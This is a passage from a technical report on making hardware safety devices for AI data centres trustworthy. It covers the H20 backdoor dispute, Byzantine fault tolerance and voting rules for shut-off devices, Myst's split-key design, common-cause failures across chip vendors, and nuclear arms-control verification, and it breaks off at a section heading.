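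Dorschel and colleagues suggest an order for such defenses. The designer first controls who can alter the files on their way to the foundry and bans ambiguous cells, both of which are cheap. Next come functional and electrical tests, then electron-microscope inspection of samples, and finally, for chips that justify the expense, imaging that can detect doping.

The survey's other proposals deal with secrecy. Ilhan and colleagues want neutral third parties to verify the chips, and data-sharing methods that let a company support a claim about its chips without revealing trade secrets. They hope rival states could then rely on the same checks. Persuading foundries to cooperate is difficult because advanced manufacturing is concentrated in a few companies, which have plenty of customers who don't ask for these measures.

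### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by unnamed American experts that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Its announcement gave no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, and its chief security officer later wrote that they had no kill switches.

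A buyer can't tell what is in a chip from government pressure for a tracking feature or from a company's denial. The best way for China to prove that the H20 has a backdoor would be to publish instructions that shut down or take over the chip, so that laboratories elsewhere could repeat the result on chips they had bought themselves. Microscope images would be weaker evidence. Flashbots points out that it is hard to tie an image to a particular chip, so an accuser could frame a manufacturer with a doctored picture or a doctored chip.

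Nvidia has the harder task, because no test can show that a chip has no hidden function. It could let examiners acceptable to both sides study the design and firmware. They could also pick H20s at random from deliveries in China and compare them with the layout. If they found nothing, a crude backdoor would be unlikely. They could still miss a few altered transistors, especially in a chip with much finer features than any in Puschner's experiment.

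Even if a chip's circuits contain no backdoor, firmware signed by Nvidia can add one later, so the examiners' finding would hold only for the firmware versions they had studied. A Chinese operator could refuse new firmware until someone had examined it, and keep the chips off any network that reaches outside the data centre. Isolating the chips would block a shutdown command sent over an outside network, but not a trojan triggered by a pattern in the data the chip is processing.

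## How do devices from several vendors guard against a compromised one?

If no inspection can prove that a particular chip hasn't been compromised, an operator can install several chips from different makers and arrange them so that one bad chip can't decide the result. Aircraft designers already use a similar arrangement to tolerate faults. The Boeing 777's main flight computer repeats its calculations on three processors and takes a majority vote (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017, *A Touch of Evil*).

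A safety device has to withstand sabotage as well as accidents. A chip with a trojan may work normally for years, then send false results, possibly in coordination with other compromised chips. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, a failure in which a component may behave in any way at all. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals trying to agree on a plan by messenger when some of them are traitors.

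### How many devices does it take?

Suppose three controllers in a data centre must either all keep the AI chips running or all shut them down. Controller A receives the operator's order and passes it to B and C. If A is compromised, it can send "run" to B and "stop" to C.

Comparing messages doesn't help B and C. B received "run" from A, but C reports that it received "stop". B would see the same messages if A were honest and C were lying, and in that case B would have to obey A. Since B can't tell the two cases apart, it keeps running. By the same reasoning, C shuts down, so the two honest controllers do different things.

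A fourth controller, D, solves the problem. B, C and D each send the other two the command they received from A, and each follows the majority of the three commands it then holds. If A sent "run" to B and "stop" to C and D, all three hold one "run" and two "stops", so they all shut down. If A sends the same command to all three and D misreports it, B and C each hold two correct copies and one false one, so they still follow A's command.

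Lamport and colleagues proved that, in general, withstanding *f* bad devices takes at least 3*f* + 1 devices in total. The example shows that three devices can't withstand one bad one. It follows that six can't withstand two, because if they could, three devices could withstand one by each simulating two of the six.

Digital signatures remove this limit. B and C can show each other the orders they received from A, and two conflicting orders with A's signature show that A is compromised. Both can then follow a rule fixed in advance, such as shutting down. The honest devices can agree no matter how many others are compromised, provided that nobody can forge an honest device's signature and that the devices can detect a missing message.

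Often each device reports to a trusted voter, so the devices don't need to agree among themselves. Then 2*f* + 1 devices are enough to tolerate *f* compromised ones, since the true reports outnumber the false ones. Signatures don't reduce this number, because they prove who sent a report but not that the report is true.

Protecting a secret takes even fewer devices. If the operator splits a key so that every piece is needed to use it, one uncompromised device that keeps its piece secret is enough to protect the key.

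| Task | Devices needed for *f* bad ones | *f* = 1 | *f* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing among themselves without signatures | 3*f* + 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Majority vote read by a trusted voter | 2*f* + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Keeping a secret split among all of them | *f* + 1 | 2 | 3 |

### Voting or blocking

Suppose an operator installs three shut-off devices, each with an independent 10% chance of being compromised. In the worst case, the attacker coordinates the compromised devices and chooses when they act.

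If the three devices decide by majority vote, the attacker must compromise at least two of them. The probability of compromising exactly two is 3 × 0.1<sup>2</sup> × 0.9 = 0.027 and the probability of compromising all three is 0.1<sup>3</sup> = 0.001, so the vote fails with probability 0.028.

Alternatively, the operator can let any one device block the AI chips from running. The attacker must then control all three devices to prevent a shutdown, and the probability of that is 0.001. But a single compromised device can stop the data centre whenever the attacker likes, and the probability that at least one of the three is compromised is 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup> = 0.271.

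| Rule for shutting down | Attacker can prevent a shutdown | Attacker can force a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| One device decides alone | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Any one of three can shut down | 0.001 | 0.271 |
| Two of three must agree | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| All three must agree | 0.271 | 0.001 |

The best rule for triggering a shut-off depends on whether an unnecessary shut-off or a failed one does more harm. An unnecessary emergency stop on a factory robot loses some production, but a failed one may kill someone, so any one device should be able to stop the robot. The same rule suits a licensing module that only pauses a chip. It would be a poor choice for an enclosure that destroys one, because a saboteur could destroy the chip by compromising a single device. It makes more sense to let any one device pause the chip but require two or three to destroy it.

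For a monitor, such as a network tap, blocking is usually the better rule. The operator accepts a record only if all three devices report the same thing, and otherwise investigates. The 0.271 is then the probability that an attacker can cause a pointless investigation, which is a nuisance but doesn't shut anything down. Each false alarm also draws attention to the bad device, which a covert adversary would want to avoid.

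Two monitors are enough to reveal a disagreement, and a third helps the operator decide which device to examine first. However, the device that disagrees with the other two may be the sound one, because both of the others could be compromised.

Adding devices strengthens a majority vote but makes it easier to abuse a rule that lets any one device shut down the data centre. With five devices, the majority vote fails with probability 0.009. Under the one-device rule, the attacker can prevent a shutdown with probability 0.00001 but can force one with probability 0.41.

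Voting also increases the risk of failure if each device is more likely than not to be compromised. If the probability of compromise were 0.6, a single device would fail 60 per cent of the time and a majority of three 65 per cent. All these figures assume that the devices fail independently, an assumption the next section examines.

### Voting on a processor's every move

Replication can protect both simple switches and general-purpose processors. *SAFER PATH* (Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby, 2012) describes a prototype processor built by researchers at Australia's defence science agency. Three processor cores run the same program, and a voting circuit sits between them and the memory. Every time the program reads or writes, the voting circuit compares the three requests and carries out the one that at least two cores made. If all three differ, it cancels the request and resets the cores.

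The team tested this by making one core misbehave, and the program still ran correctly. When they altered two cores in the same way, the false request went through because the voter follows the majority.

The design calls for cores designed and manufactured by different companies, so that no single trojan is in all of them. But the prototype had 30 identical cores in ten groups of three, all on one field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can configure. It therefore tested the voting circuit but not the protection that different vendors would provide.

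*Hardware Trojan Resistant Computation using Heterogeneous COTS Processors* (Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby, 2013) describes a system with three different processor designs. The processors can't run in step because they use different machine code and take different amounts of time on each task. A voter therefore compares only their requests to a shared memory, and waits until all three have made the same one.

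That prototype required all its processors to agree, so the whole system halted whenever one of them reset or made a request out of order. It was also no faster than its slowest processor. A program that searched for prime numbers took 732 seconds on the slowest processor alone and 1,436 seconds on three processors with voting.

A related approach varies the software instead of the hardware. In *N-Variant Systems*, Cox, Evans and colleagues run two or more versions of a program on the same input and watch for differences in behaviour. For example, two versions can use memory addresses that don't overlap. An attack that relies on a particular address may work on one version, but the address is invalid on the other, which raises an alarm. Even an attacker who knows exactly how the versions differ can't compromise both with this kind of attack, and can at worst shut down the service.

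This protects a tap's firmware well against a known class of software attack, but it does little against a hardware trojan if all the versions run on the same chip.

### The voter becomes the new target

An attacker who controls the voter controls the result, however many of the processors are honest. Beaumont and colleagues accept that their voter has to be free of trojans, but argue that a small, repetitive circuit is much easier to check than a whole processor. In the 2012 prototype, the voting and switching circuits for all 30 cores used 1,096 of the FPGA's basic logic units, compared with 2,516 for a single core. But the voter was on the same FPGA as the cores, so a malicious FPGA could have corrupted both. A real device would need the voter on a separate chip that inspectors can examine.

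Some safety functions don't need a voting chip. Each of three taps could sign its own hashes and send them to the verifier, who chooses the computer that compares them. Lamport and colleagues mention this option of having the users of the output do the voting.

For shut-off devices, the wiring can guard against a compromised one. Three switches in series, each controlled by a different device, let any one device cut the power. Three parallel branches, each with switches in series controlled by a different pair of devices, create a two-out-of-three rule, in which power flows only while at least two devices keep their switches closed. Anyone can inspect such a circuit, but it still needs a seal or camera to stop somebody from running a wire around it.

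Comparing complicated results requires dividing the work differently. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) describes a small trusted device that checks a prover's claim about an AI calculation by having a fast, untrusted chip repeat it. The small device gives the chip the inputs but not the prover's claimed answer, so a malicious chip has to do the calculation instead of simply returning that answer.

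The inputs need as much care as the voter, because honest devices produce the same output only if they receive the same input. A faulty sensor can send different values to different devices. Connecting all the devices to one wire doesn't fully solve this. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty component can send a borderline signal, which some devices read as 0 and others as 1. A tap's designer should therefore expect occasional mismatches between honest chips and decide beforehand how to investigate them.

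### Why copying a device does not protect its key

A tap's calculations should be repeated on several devices, but its signing key should not be copied onto each of them. If three devices each hold a copy of the key, an attacker needs to compromise only one. With the earlier probabilities, making three copies raises the risk that an attacker gets the key from 0.1 to 0.271. In slides also titled *A Touch of Evil*, Mavroudis makes the same criticism of fault-tolerant computers, saying that they are only as secure as their weakest chip.

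In SAFER PATH, voting stops a compromised core from sending secrets out through the memory or the ordinary outputs, but the core could still leak them through radio emissions or its power use. The designers therefore moved the program to another group of cores each time it had generated 32 bits of material from a 128-bit encryption key. No core had access to more than 32 bits at a time, but the program ran about 2.3 times slower.

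Those 32 bits are still real key material, however. Beaumont and colleagues acknowledge that every group might contain a core that leaks everything it handles, and an attacker could then collect the pieces. Every version in an N-variant system processes the complete data, so the system doesn't divide secrets.

### How Myst splits a key

Mavroudis and colleagues built Myst, a hardware security module in which no chip ever holds the whole key. It has 120 smart cards on one circuit board, divided into 40 groups of three, and each group contains cards from three manufacturers. The cards in a group, called a quorum, must act together to produce a result. An untrusted FPGA passes messages between the cards and the outside world. The cards sign their messages and encrypt the confidential ones, so a malicious FPGA can block messages but can't read secrets or forge replies.

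Myst uses elliptic-curve cryptography, in which a private key is a number *x* and the public key is *Y* = *xG*, where *G* is a fixed point on a curve. Computing *Y* from *x* is easy, but the system is secure only if nobody can compute *x* from *Y*. A group of three cards creates a key as follows.

1. Each card picks a secret random number, *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> or *x*<sub>3</sub>, and multiplies it by *G* to get its own public value, *Y*<sub>1</sub>, *Y*<sub>2</sub> or *Y*<sub>3</sub>.
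2. Each card sends the others a hash of its public value.
3. When every card has all the hashes, the cards exchange the public values and check them against the hashes. If one doesn't match, they stop.
4. The cards add the three public values to get the group's public key, *Y*.

The matching private key is *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>3</sub>, but no card ever computes this sum. Two colluding cards hold only two of the numbers, which reveal nothing about the total because the third could be anything.

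Each card first sends a hash of its value, which commits it to that value before it sees the others. Without the hashes, a malicious third card could wait for *Y*<sub>1</sub> and *Y*<sub>2</sub>, choose a private key *z*, and announce *zG* − *Y*<sub>1</sub> − *Y*<sub>2</sub> as its own value. The three values would then add up to *zG*, and the card would know the group's entire private key.

The cards can decrypt a message together because multiplication can be done in parts. The sender picks a random number *r* and sends *rG* together with *M* + *rY*, where *M* is the message. Each card multiplies *rG* by its own secret number and returns the result. The host, the computer that requested the decryption, adds the three results to get *rY* and subtracts that from *M* + *rY* to recover *M*. The cards don't need to exchange data with one another, and none of them obtains the message.

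Signing is similar. For each signature, card *i* uses a fresh random number *r<sub>i</sub>* and returns

*s<sub>i</sub>* = *r<sub>i</sub>* − *x<sub>i</sub>e* mod *n*

where *e* is a hash that depends on the message and *n* is a public constant. The host adds the three parts to make one signature, which anyone can check with the group's public key. Every card refuses to use the same *r<sub>i</sub>* twice. If it signed two messages with one *r<sub>i</sub>*, an attacker could subtract one result from the other, cancel out *r<sub>i</sub>* and calculate *x<sub>i</sub>*.

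### How fast it is

A decryption took 119 milliseconds. Because the cards work at the same time, increasing the group from one card to up to ten added less than 0.8 per cent to that time. Signing took about 517 milliseconds regardless of group size, after preparation that the cards can do in advance. Key generation took about 90 milliseconds longer for each additional card, since every card has to exchange values with the others, but a device rarely needs a new key.

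With all 40 groups working, Myst performed 315 decryptions or 77 signatures a second. That is slow for a busy web service but fast enough for many safety devices. For example, a network tap could combine its hashes and sign one summary every second, which needs only one group of three cards.

The parts are cheap too. Mavroudis puts the price of a smart card at $1 to $20, and describes a home-made version with three or four card readers on a USB hub for about $60. A commercial hardware security module costs more than $10,000, though it also has an enclosure and is much faster.

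### What Myst assumes

Myst keeps a key secret if at least one card is uncompromised. Even if every card is compromised, the key is safe as long as the cards are controlled by different attackers who don't cooperate. If each card has an independent 0.1 chance of being compromised, a group of three fails with probability 0.1<sup>3</sup>, or 0.001, and each extra card makes failure ten times less likely. Mavroudis and colleagues admit that a buyer of finished chips can't easily estimate the chance that one is compromised, so the formula is more useful for showing the value of adding cards than for measuring a real group's risk.

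The operator has to choose which parts to diversify. Three cards with different brand names are no better than one if an attacker had access to the factory that made them all.

All the cards also run the same program, so a mistake in it could expose every piece of the key at once. Mavroudis calls this code a "single point of failure" and tells users to review it. Myst's signatures also have a limited security proof, which covers only a small, fixed number of requests and whose guarantee weakens quickly as that number grows. A tap that signs every second would need a signing method with a stronger proof.

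One bad card can also stop its group from working, since the group needs every piece of the key. The operator can avoid this by splitting the key so that any two of three cards can use it, but this also lets two bad cards steal the key. Mavroudis and colleagues preferred to require all three, because a card that stops working is easier to notice and replace than one that quietly leaks.

Myst can load the same key into several groups of cards, so that another group takes over when a card wears out. This doesn't protect against deliberate blocking, because each group contains cards from the same three manufacturers. If a trojan stops all of one manufacturer's cards, all 40 groups stop.

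The most serious limitation for a safety device is that a secure key can be used to sign a false statement. Someone who takes over an authorised host can't extract the key from Myst, but can make the cards sign anything. If one compromised chip computes a tap's hash and three uncompromised cards sign the result, the signature will be valid even if the hash is wrong.

A tap could avoid this by splitting the key among three devices. Each would calculate the hash itself and sign with its piece of the key only if the results matched. A valid signature would require all three to agree, so the verifier would need no voter, and a false hash could get a valid signature only if all three devices were bad. A single bad device could still withhold its part of the signature, but the verifier would notice that the signature was missing.

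### Which safety functions can be replicated cheaply?

Hashing is close to ideal for replication because it needs little circuitry, and uncompromised chips from different makers produce exactly the same hash from the same data. Optical splitters, which are pieces of glass without electronics, can copy the light in a cable to several chips. Cankaya recommends building taps from separate, minimal devices with different supply chains and comparing their hashes. The design by Cankaya and colleagues also relies on matching hashes to let rivals check each other's chips (described in a later section). Checking the signature on a licence is just as suitable for replication, because the result is either yes or no.

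Measurements need some tolerance because two uncompromised power meters will rarely give identical readings. With three meters, the operator can use the middle reading. If two uncompromised meters read 1,000 and 1,004 kilowatts, the middle reading will be between those values whatever a compromised third meter reports. The same method can work for clocks, although Cankaya prefers to leave timestamps out of the tap's messages because their last digits could carry hidden information that nobody can check.

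Working random number generators should produce different numbers, so the operator combines their outputs instead of comparing them. In Myst, each card encrypts its random number for the host, which combines the numbers and hashes the result. One good generator is enough to make the output unpredictable, provided that the bad ones have no access to its number before they produce theirs. This would protect against the weakened generator from the previous section, as long as another card's generator worked properly.

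AI calculations are much harder to replicate. Running every training job on three makes of AI chip would roughly triple a data centre's largest expense, and the results still wouldn't match exactly. Chips round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 leaves it at 1.00. But if the chip first adds the two small numbers to get 0.008, the total is 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. Different makes of chip divide up the same calculation differently, and a large model involves billions of such additions.

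If the comparator accepts small differences, a compromised chip can use them to hide data. For example, if the margin allows four values for a number, the chip can send two hidden bits in each such number.

Another approach is to make the chips add in the same order. Cankaya cites a system called Verde that does this and gets identical results from several models of chip, all made by Nvidia. He proposes recording enough about the original calculation for another machine to imitate its rounding: the chip model, the exact AI model, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. A different kind of processor could then reproduce the result exactly. Cankaya has shown this for Qwen3 4B, a small language model, with an emulator that he hasn't yet optimised for speed. An operator would therefore rerun only a random sample of the AI work,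 but would replicate the hashing and licence checks in full.

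## How independent are different vendors?

Myst's security improves tenfold with each extra card only if the cards fail independently. Mavroudis and colleagues write the chance that a group of *k* chips keeps its secret as 1 − *p<sup>k</sup>*, where *p* is the chance that any one chip is compromised. They assume that an attacker can't breach every supplier, and tell operators to choose chips whose supply chains don't overlap. But the supply chains of different brands often do overlap, and a single flaw or attack at a shared point can defeat several devices at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

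### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Let *c* be the chance that some shared cause compromises every device. The chance that an attacker gets them all is then

*c* + (1 − *c*)*p<sup>k</sup>*

With *p* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.01, the result for three vendors is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.011, which is about eleven times the figure for independent devices.

| Vendors | All compromised, if independent | All compromised, with a 0.01 shared cause |
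|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0199 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0110 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0100 |

The second and third vendors are worth having, but a fourth lowers the overall risk by only 8 per cent. Halving the risk that the vendors share would lower the overall risk by 45 per cent, to about 0.006, without adding a device.

These values are illustrative. Buyers can't easily estimate *p*, and *c* is even harder to estimate because it depends on the suppliers' own suppliers. Even if the makers share nothing, a determined attacker can make compromises correlated by targeting all of them. A state that wants the key in a network tap will try all three chip makers, so an operator who finds a trojan in one chip should suspect the other two more.

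### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known test of independence comes from software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two American universities write the same program without discussing it. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million.

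The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 7 in 10,000. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times in one million cases, but this happened 1,255 times. The gap is much wider for larger groups. Three or more programs would have been expected to fail together about once in two million cases, but they did so 704 times in one million. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

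Four of the students made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but sometimes does when a computer rounds the numbers. Working at different universities didn't prevent shared faults, since those the researchers first analysed all involved programs from both universities. Experience didn't prevent them either, as the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

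Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of running several versions of a program and voting on the result, criticized the study, as did some of his former students. They argued that the programs came from a casual class exercise with too little testing, that the problem was too small to allow real diversity, and that their own experiments had found few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that UCLA had counted identical faults without testing whether the programs failed together more often than chance would predict. Different faults can also cause programs to fail on the same input if that input is difficult.

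A NASA experiment settled whether separately written programs fail independently. Four universities produced 20 programs by a method close to UCLA's, and the group that analysed them, which included one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis of independent failures. Its report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, explains that experience with hardware had misled people, because parts that physically wear out fail independently but design faults don't necessarily do so.

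Diversity can still reduce failures. According to Knight and Leveson, voting among three of their programs cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, a seventeenfold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about 0.000001. The operator of a voting system should therefore expect a gain, but possibly a far smaller one than the formula gives.

It is still uncertain how much a better development method would help. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that very reliable versions fail independently. For instance, if two programs each fail once in a million cases and their failures are independent, both would fail together once in a trillion cases, which is too rare to check by testing.

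According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the question has become practical again because language models can write extra versions cheaply, and people have begun experimenting with this. A tap's designer could generate three versions of the firmware in an afternoon. But versions from one model would probably share that model's tendencies, so the designer should use different models and check how often the versions fail together.

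These experiments concern honest mistakes. An attacker looks for shared weaknesses on purpose, so deliberate attacks could be even more closely linked.

### One flaw under several brands

Infineon, a German chip maker, sells security chips that other companies build into smart cards, computers and login tokens. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) describes a flaw in the software library that generates keys on these chips. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and is secure only if nobody can work out the primes. The library's primes had a particular structure, which let an attacker calculate them from the public key alone. Breaking a 2,048-bit key cost at most about $40,000 at 2017 prices, and a 1,024-bit key less than $80.

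The researchers confirmed about 760,000 weak keys and thought the true number could be 100 to 1,000 times higher. Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu all issued updates or guidance. The flaw had been in certified products since at least 2012, so requiring certification would not have kept it out. Two of the discoverers, Petr Svenda and Dusan Klinec, also worked on Myst. Myst uses elliptic-curve keys, which the flaw did not affect.

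Nemec and colleagues suggested, as one remedy, switching the affected chips from RSA to elliptic curves. In 2024, Thomas Roche of the security laboratory NinjaLab disclosed EUCLEAK, an attack on elliptic-curve signatures made by Infineon chips. An attacker who has the device in a laboratory can use the chip's electromagnetic emissions during signing to extract its key and clone it. An operator who switched to elliptic curves but kept the same chips could therefore have avoided the RSA flaw and still been vulnerable to EUCLEAK.

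Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024) lists five lines of the company's login keys as affected and says its small hardware security module may be too. The total number of affected products is unclear. Kondziela's account of reproducing the attack, *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (2025), says only that many other devices use the chip.

The example that spans the most brands is in server management. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart the machine or replace its software remotely, even when the server is off. Many manufacturers buy the controller's firmware, MegaRAC, from a company named AMI. Eclypsium's *BMC&C* (2022) describes five flaws in MegaRAC and names 17 companies known to have used it, including Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), Lenovo, Huawei and Nvidia.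 One of the 17, Inspur, said that it was not affected. One of the flaws was a default administrator password that people had mentioned online as early as 2014.

A later MegaRAC flaw let a remote attacker create an administrator account without logging in. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* confirms the flaw in devices from HPE, Asus and ASRock Rack, and reports that more than a dozen manufacturers are downstream in the supply chain. The Stack's *CVSS 10 bug in baseboard firmware exploited in the wild* names eight affected brands. NIST's database entry, *CVE-2024-54085*, records that the flaw was added to the US government's list of actively exploited flaws on 25 June 2025.

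Buying firmware from different vendors doesn't help if the flaw is in a standard they all follow. Many controllers use a protocol called IPMI, which will send anyone a value they can use to test password guesses offline. In May 2026, 24,650 of the 36,872 controllers that researchers found on the public internet did this, according to The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026). Some were in Supermicro and HPE servers at companies that rent out AI chips. No patch exists, because the controllers are doing what the standard requires.

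Separate teams have also made related mistakes when implementing IPMI, much as Knight and Leveson's students did. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* reports that in August 2026 the researcher HD Moore presented 123 flaws in controllers and their firmware from eight vendors. Many belonged to a few recurring types, such as flaws that let an attacker skip a login step.

### The layers beneath a brand name

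A brand usually identifies the company that sold a device, but the buyer can't see most of the companies that helped make it. The table shows where different brands of AI and monitoring hardware tend to rely on the same companies.

| Layer | What different brands share | What an attacker there could do |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | TSMC makes the leading AI chips of Nvidia, AMD and Google, and had about 70 per cent of contract chip-making revenue in 2025 | Add a trojan during manufacture |
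| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens supply most of the tools | Alter a circuit as the software turns the design into a layout |
| Licensed circuits and code | Nvidia, Amazon and Google all use Arm technology in server processors, and many brands used Infineon's library | Put one flaw in every product that includes the block |
| Firmware | 17 companies have used MegaRAC | Take control of the server from a distance |
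| Assembly plants | Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta build servers for several brands | Swap or add components |
| Distributors | One reseller may deliver every brand in an order | Intercept all the devices together |
| Legal jurisdiction | Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google are all American | Order companies to cooperate in secret |

AI chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google are all made by the same foundry, and the three companies have the same home government. Network taps offer more choice because their chips can use older manufacturing processes, which are available from GlobalFoundries in the United States, STMicroelectronics in France and Samsung in South Korea, among others. Tap chips from these three foundries would probably still be designed with software from the same few companies.

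Firmware is the layer most likely to change after purchase. Network World reports that Supermicro's newest servers use OpenBMC, an open-source project that other companies also use. Anyone can inspect open-source code, but each brand that adopts it also inherits its flaws. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's login system in September. The firmware that starts the main processor has the same problem. *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* (Harper, 2026) reports that an attack on it was already circulating in October.

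### Choosing parts that differ where it matters

The number of devices an attacker has to control determines which layers need to differ. Suppose an operator buys three taps. Each foundry has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised, and if it is, so is every chip it made for the operator. Each tap also has a separate 5 per cent chance of being compromised in some other way.

| Foundries used | Attacker controls all three taps | Attacker controls at least two |
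|---|---|---|
| One for all three taps | 0.050 | 0.057 |
| One for two taps, another for the third | 0.005 | 0.061 |
| Three | 0.0009 | 0.027 |

If the three taps must agree, or if each holds part of a key, a second foundry cuts the risk by about 90 per cent. If they decide by majority vote, a second foundry slightly raises the risk, because the two taps from the first foundry can still outvote the third and there are now two foundries that could be compromised. An operator who uses majority voting needs a third foundry or a different rule.

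An operator could choose the parts as follows.

1. **Decide who the attacker is and what they can reach.** A state may be able to give orders to every company in its territory. A commercial actor is more likely to use a known firmware flaw or bribe a distributor.
2. **List the supplier at every layer.** For each candidate device, ask for the chip's part number, its foundry, its cryptographic library and the origin of its firmware. Eclypsium found an outdated open-source component inside MegaRAC and recommends software bills of materials, which list everything that a program contains. If a supplier won't answer, assume that the layer is shared.
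3. **Reject sets with a fatal overlap.** If the attacker could use one layer to control as many devices as they need, change one of the devices.
4. **Separate the cheap layers anyway.** Different resellers and delivery dates cost little. Using two signature methods would have protected a tap against the RSA flaw in Infineon's library.
5. **Test the devices together.** Give all of them the same unusual inputs and record when they fail on the same one. This is easy for hashing, because a trusted computer can calculate the right answer.
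6. **Inspect whatever is still shared.** If all the chips come from one foundry, spend the inspection budget on imaging samples. If they all run the same firmware, spend it on auditing the code.
7. **Repeat the comparison after every update or change of supplier.** Two devices can be independent when the operator buys them and run the same firmware three years later.

Knight and Leveson make a similar recommendation for software. They point out that hardware engineers search for common failure modes and change the designs to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the designs different.

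### What diversity costs

Using three kinds of firmware roughly triples the code to audit and requires three sets of updates. AMI could not repair its customers' servers itself, because each manufacturer had to build the fix into its own update, and each data centre then had to take the machines out of service to install it. With three suppliers, at least one device will have a known flaw on more days of the year. The operator also has to watch three companies for changes of ownership, factory or subcontractor.

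A rarely used product has fewer people looking for its flaws. Nemec and colleagues discovered the Infineon flaw by studying a large number of keys from many smart cards, and nobody is likely to do that for a chip with a few hundred users. Yet popularity is weak protection, since that flaw went unreported for about five years in some of the most widely used security chips. By the time Yubico warned its customers about EUCLEAK, it had already replaced Infineon's library with its own in newer products, partly to reduce its exposure to suppliers. Those products no longer inherit flaws from Infineon's library, but Yubico now has to find the flaws in its own code, which fewer companies use.

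Buying another version also leaves less money for checking the first. When Knight and Leveson replied to their critics, they knew of only one university experiment that had compared the two approaches, and they said that running several versions would not be their first choice for making software safer. An operator can probably afford both for a small function such as hashing, but for a whole server's firmware, a thorough audit of one version may be a better use of the money than light audits of three.

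## Can two parties that distrust each other rely on the same safety device?

A network tap in an inspected data centre has to satisfy two parties, whereas an operator choosing between suppliers only has to satisfy itself. The verifier fears that the tap will report false data to help the prover, and the prover fears that it will secretly collect information for the verifier. Reassuring one party tends to worry the other. For example, if the verifier supplies the tap and the prover takes it apart to look for a hidden transmitter, the verifier can't be sure that the prover put it back together unchanged.

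### Measuring a warhead without revealing its design

Nuclear arms control has had this problem for decades. A country that agrees to dismantle warheads, known as the host, has to convince inspectors that the objects it presents are real warheads. Radiation measurements can show this, but they also reveal secrets about the design. The host therefore wants proof that the measuring equipment won't leak those secrets, and the inspector wants proof that the host hasn't rigged the equipment.

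New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, gave the host country extensive access to inspectors' equipment. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that inspectors had to send their equipment 30 days ahead. The host could examine and partly dismantle it for eight hours with an inspector present, and kept it in its own storage between visits. This was tolerable because the equipment only counted neutrons, mainly to confirm that certain objects contained no nuclear material. Inspectors tested the counters with a radioactive source but did little to check their software.

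More detailed measurements would increase the incentive to cheat. In one attack that Vavrek and colleagues tried, altered software counts a random 10 per cent of the radiation twice, but only during the hour of the inspection. The host could then present a warhead with 10 per cent of its nuclear material missing, and a test on any other day would find nothing wrong. To detect such tampering, the inspector runs the equipment through a secret sequence of random settings, including false clock times, before handing it over and again when it comes back. This exposed both kinds of tampering the team tried on a laboratory detector. The procedure helps the inspector, but it doesn't show the host that the equipment won't reveal secrets.

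An information barrier is meant to satisfy both sides by processing the raw measurement and showing the inspector only "pass" or "fail". *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviews prototypes dating back to the late 1980s. The designers wanted the prototypes to be simple, but one ran Windows XP, and an earlier device by Kütt and Glaser's team ran Linux on an 866 MHz chip. After thirty years, no barrier was good enough that a host would allow it near a classified object and an inspector would have high confidence in the result. The inspector might also need to examine the barrier after the measurement, which is when the host would least want anyone to open it.

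### A 1970s processor, and a circuit with no processor

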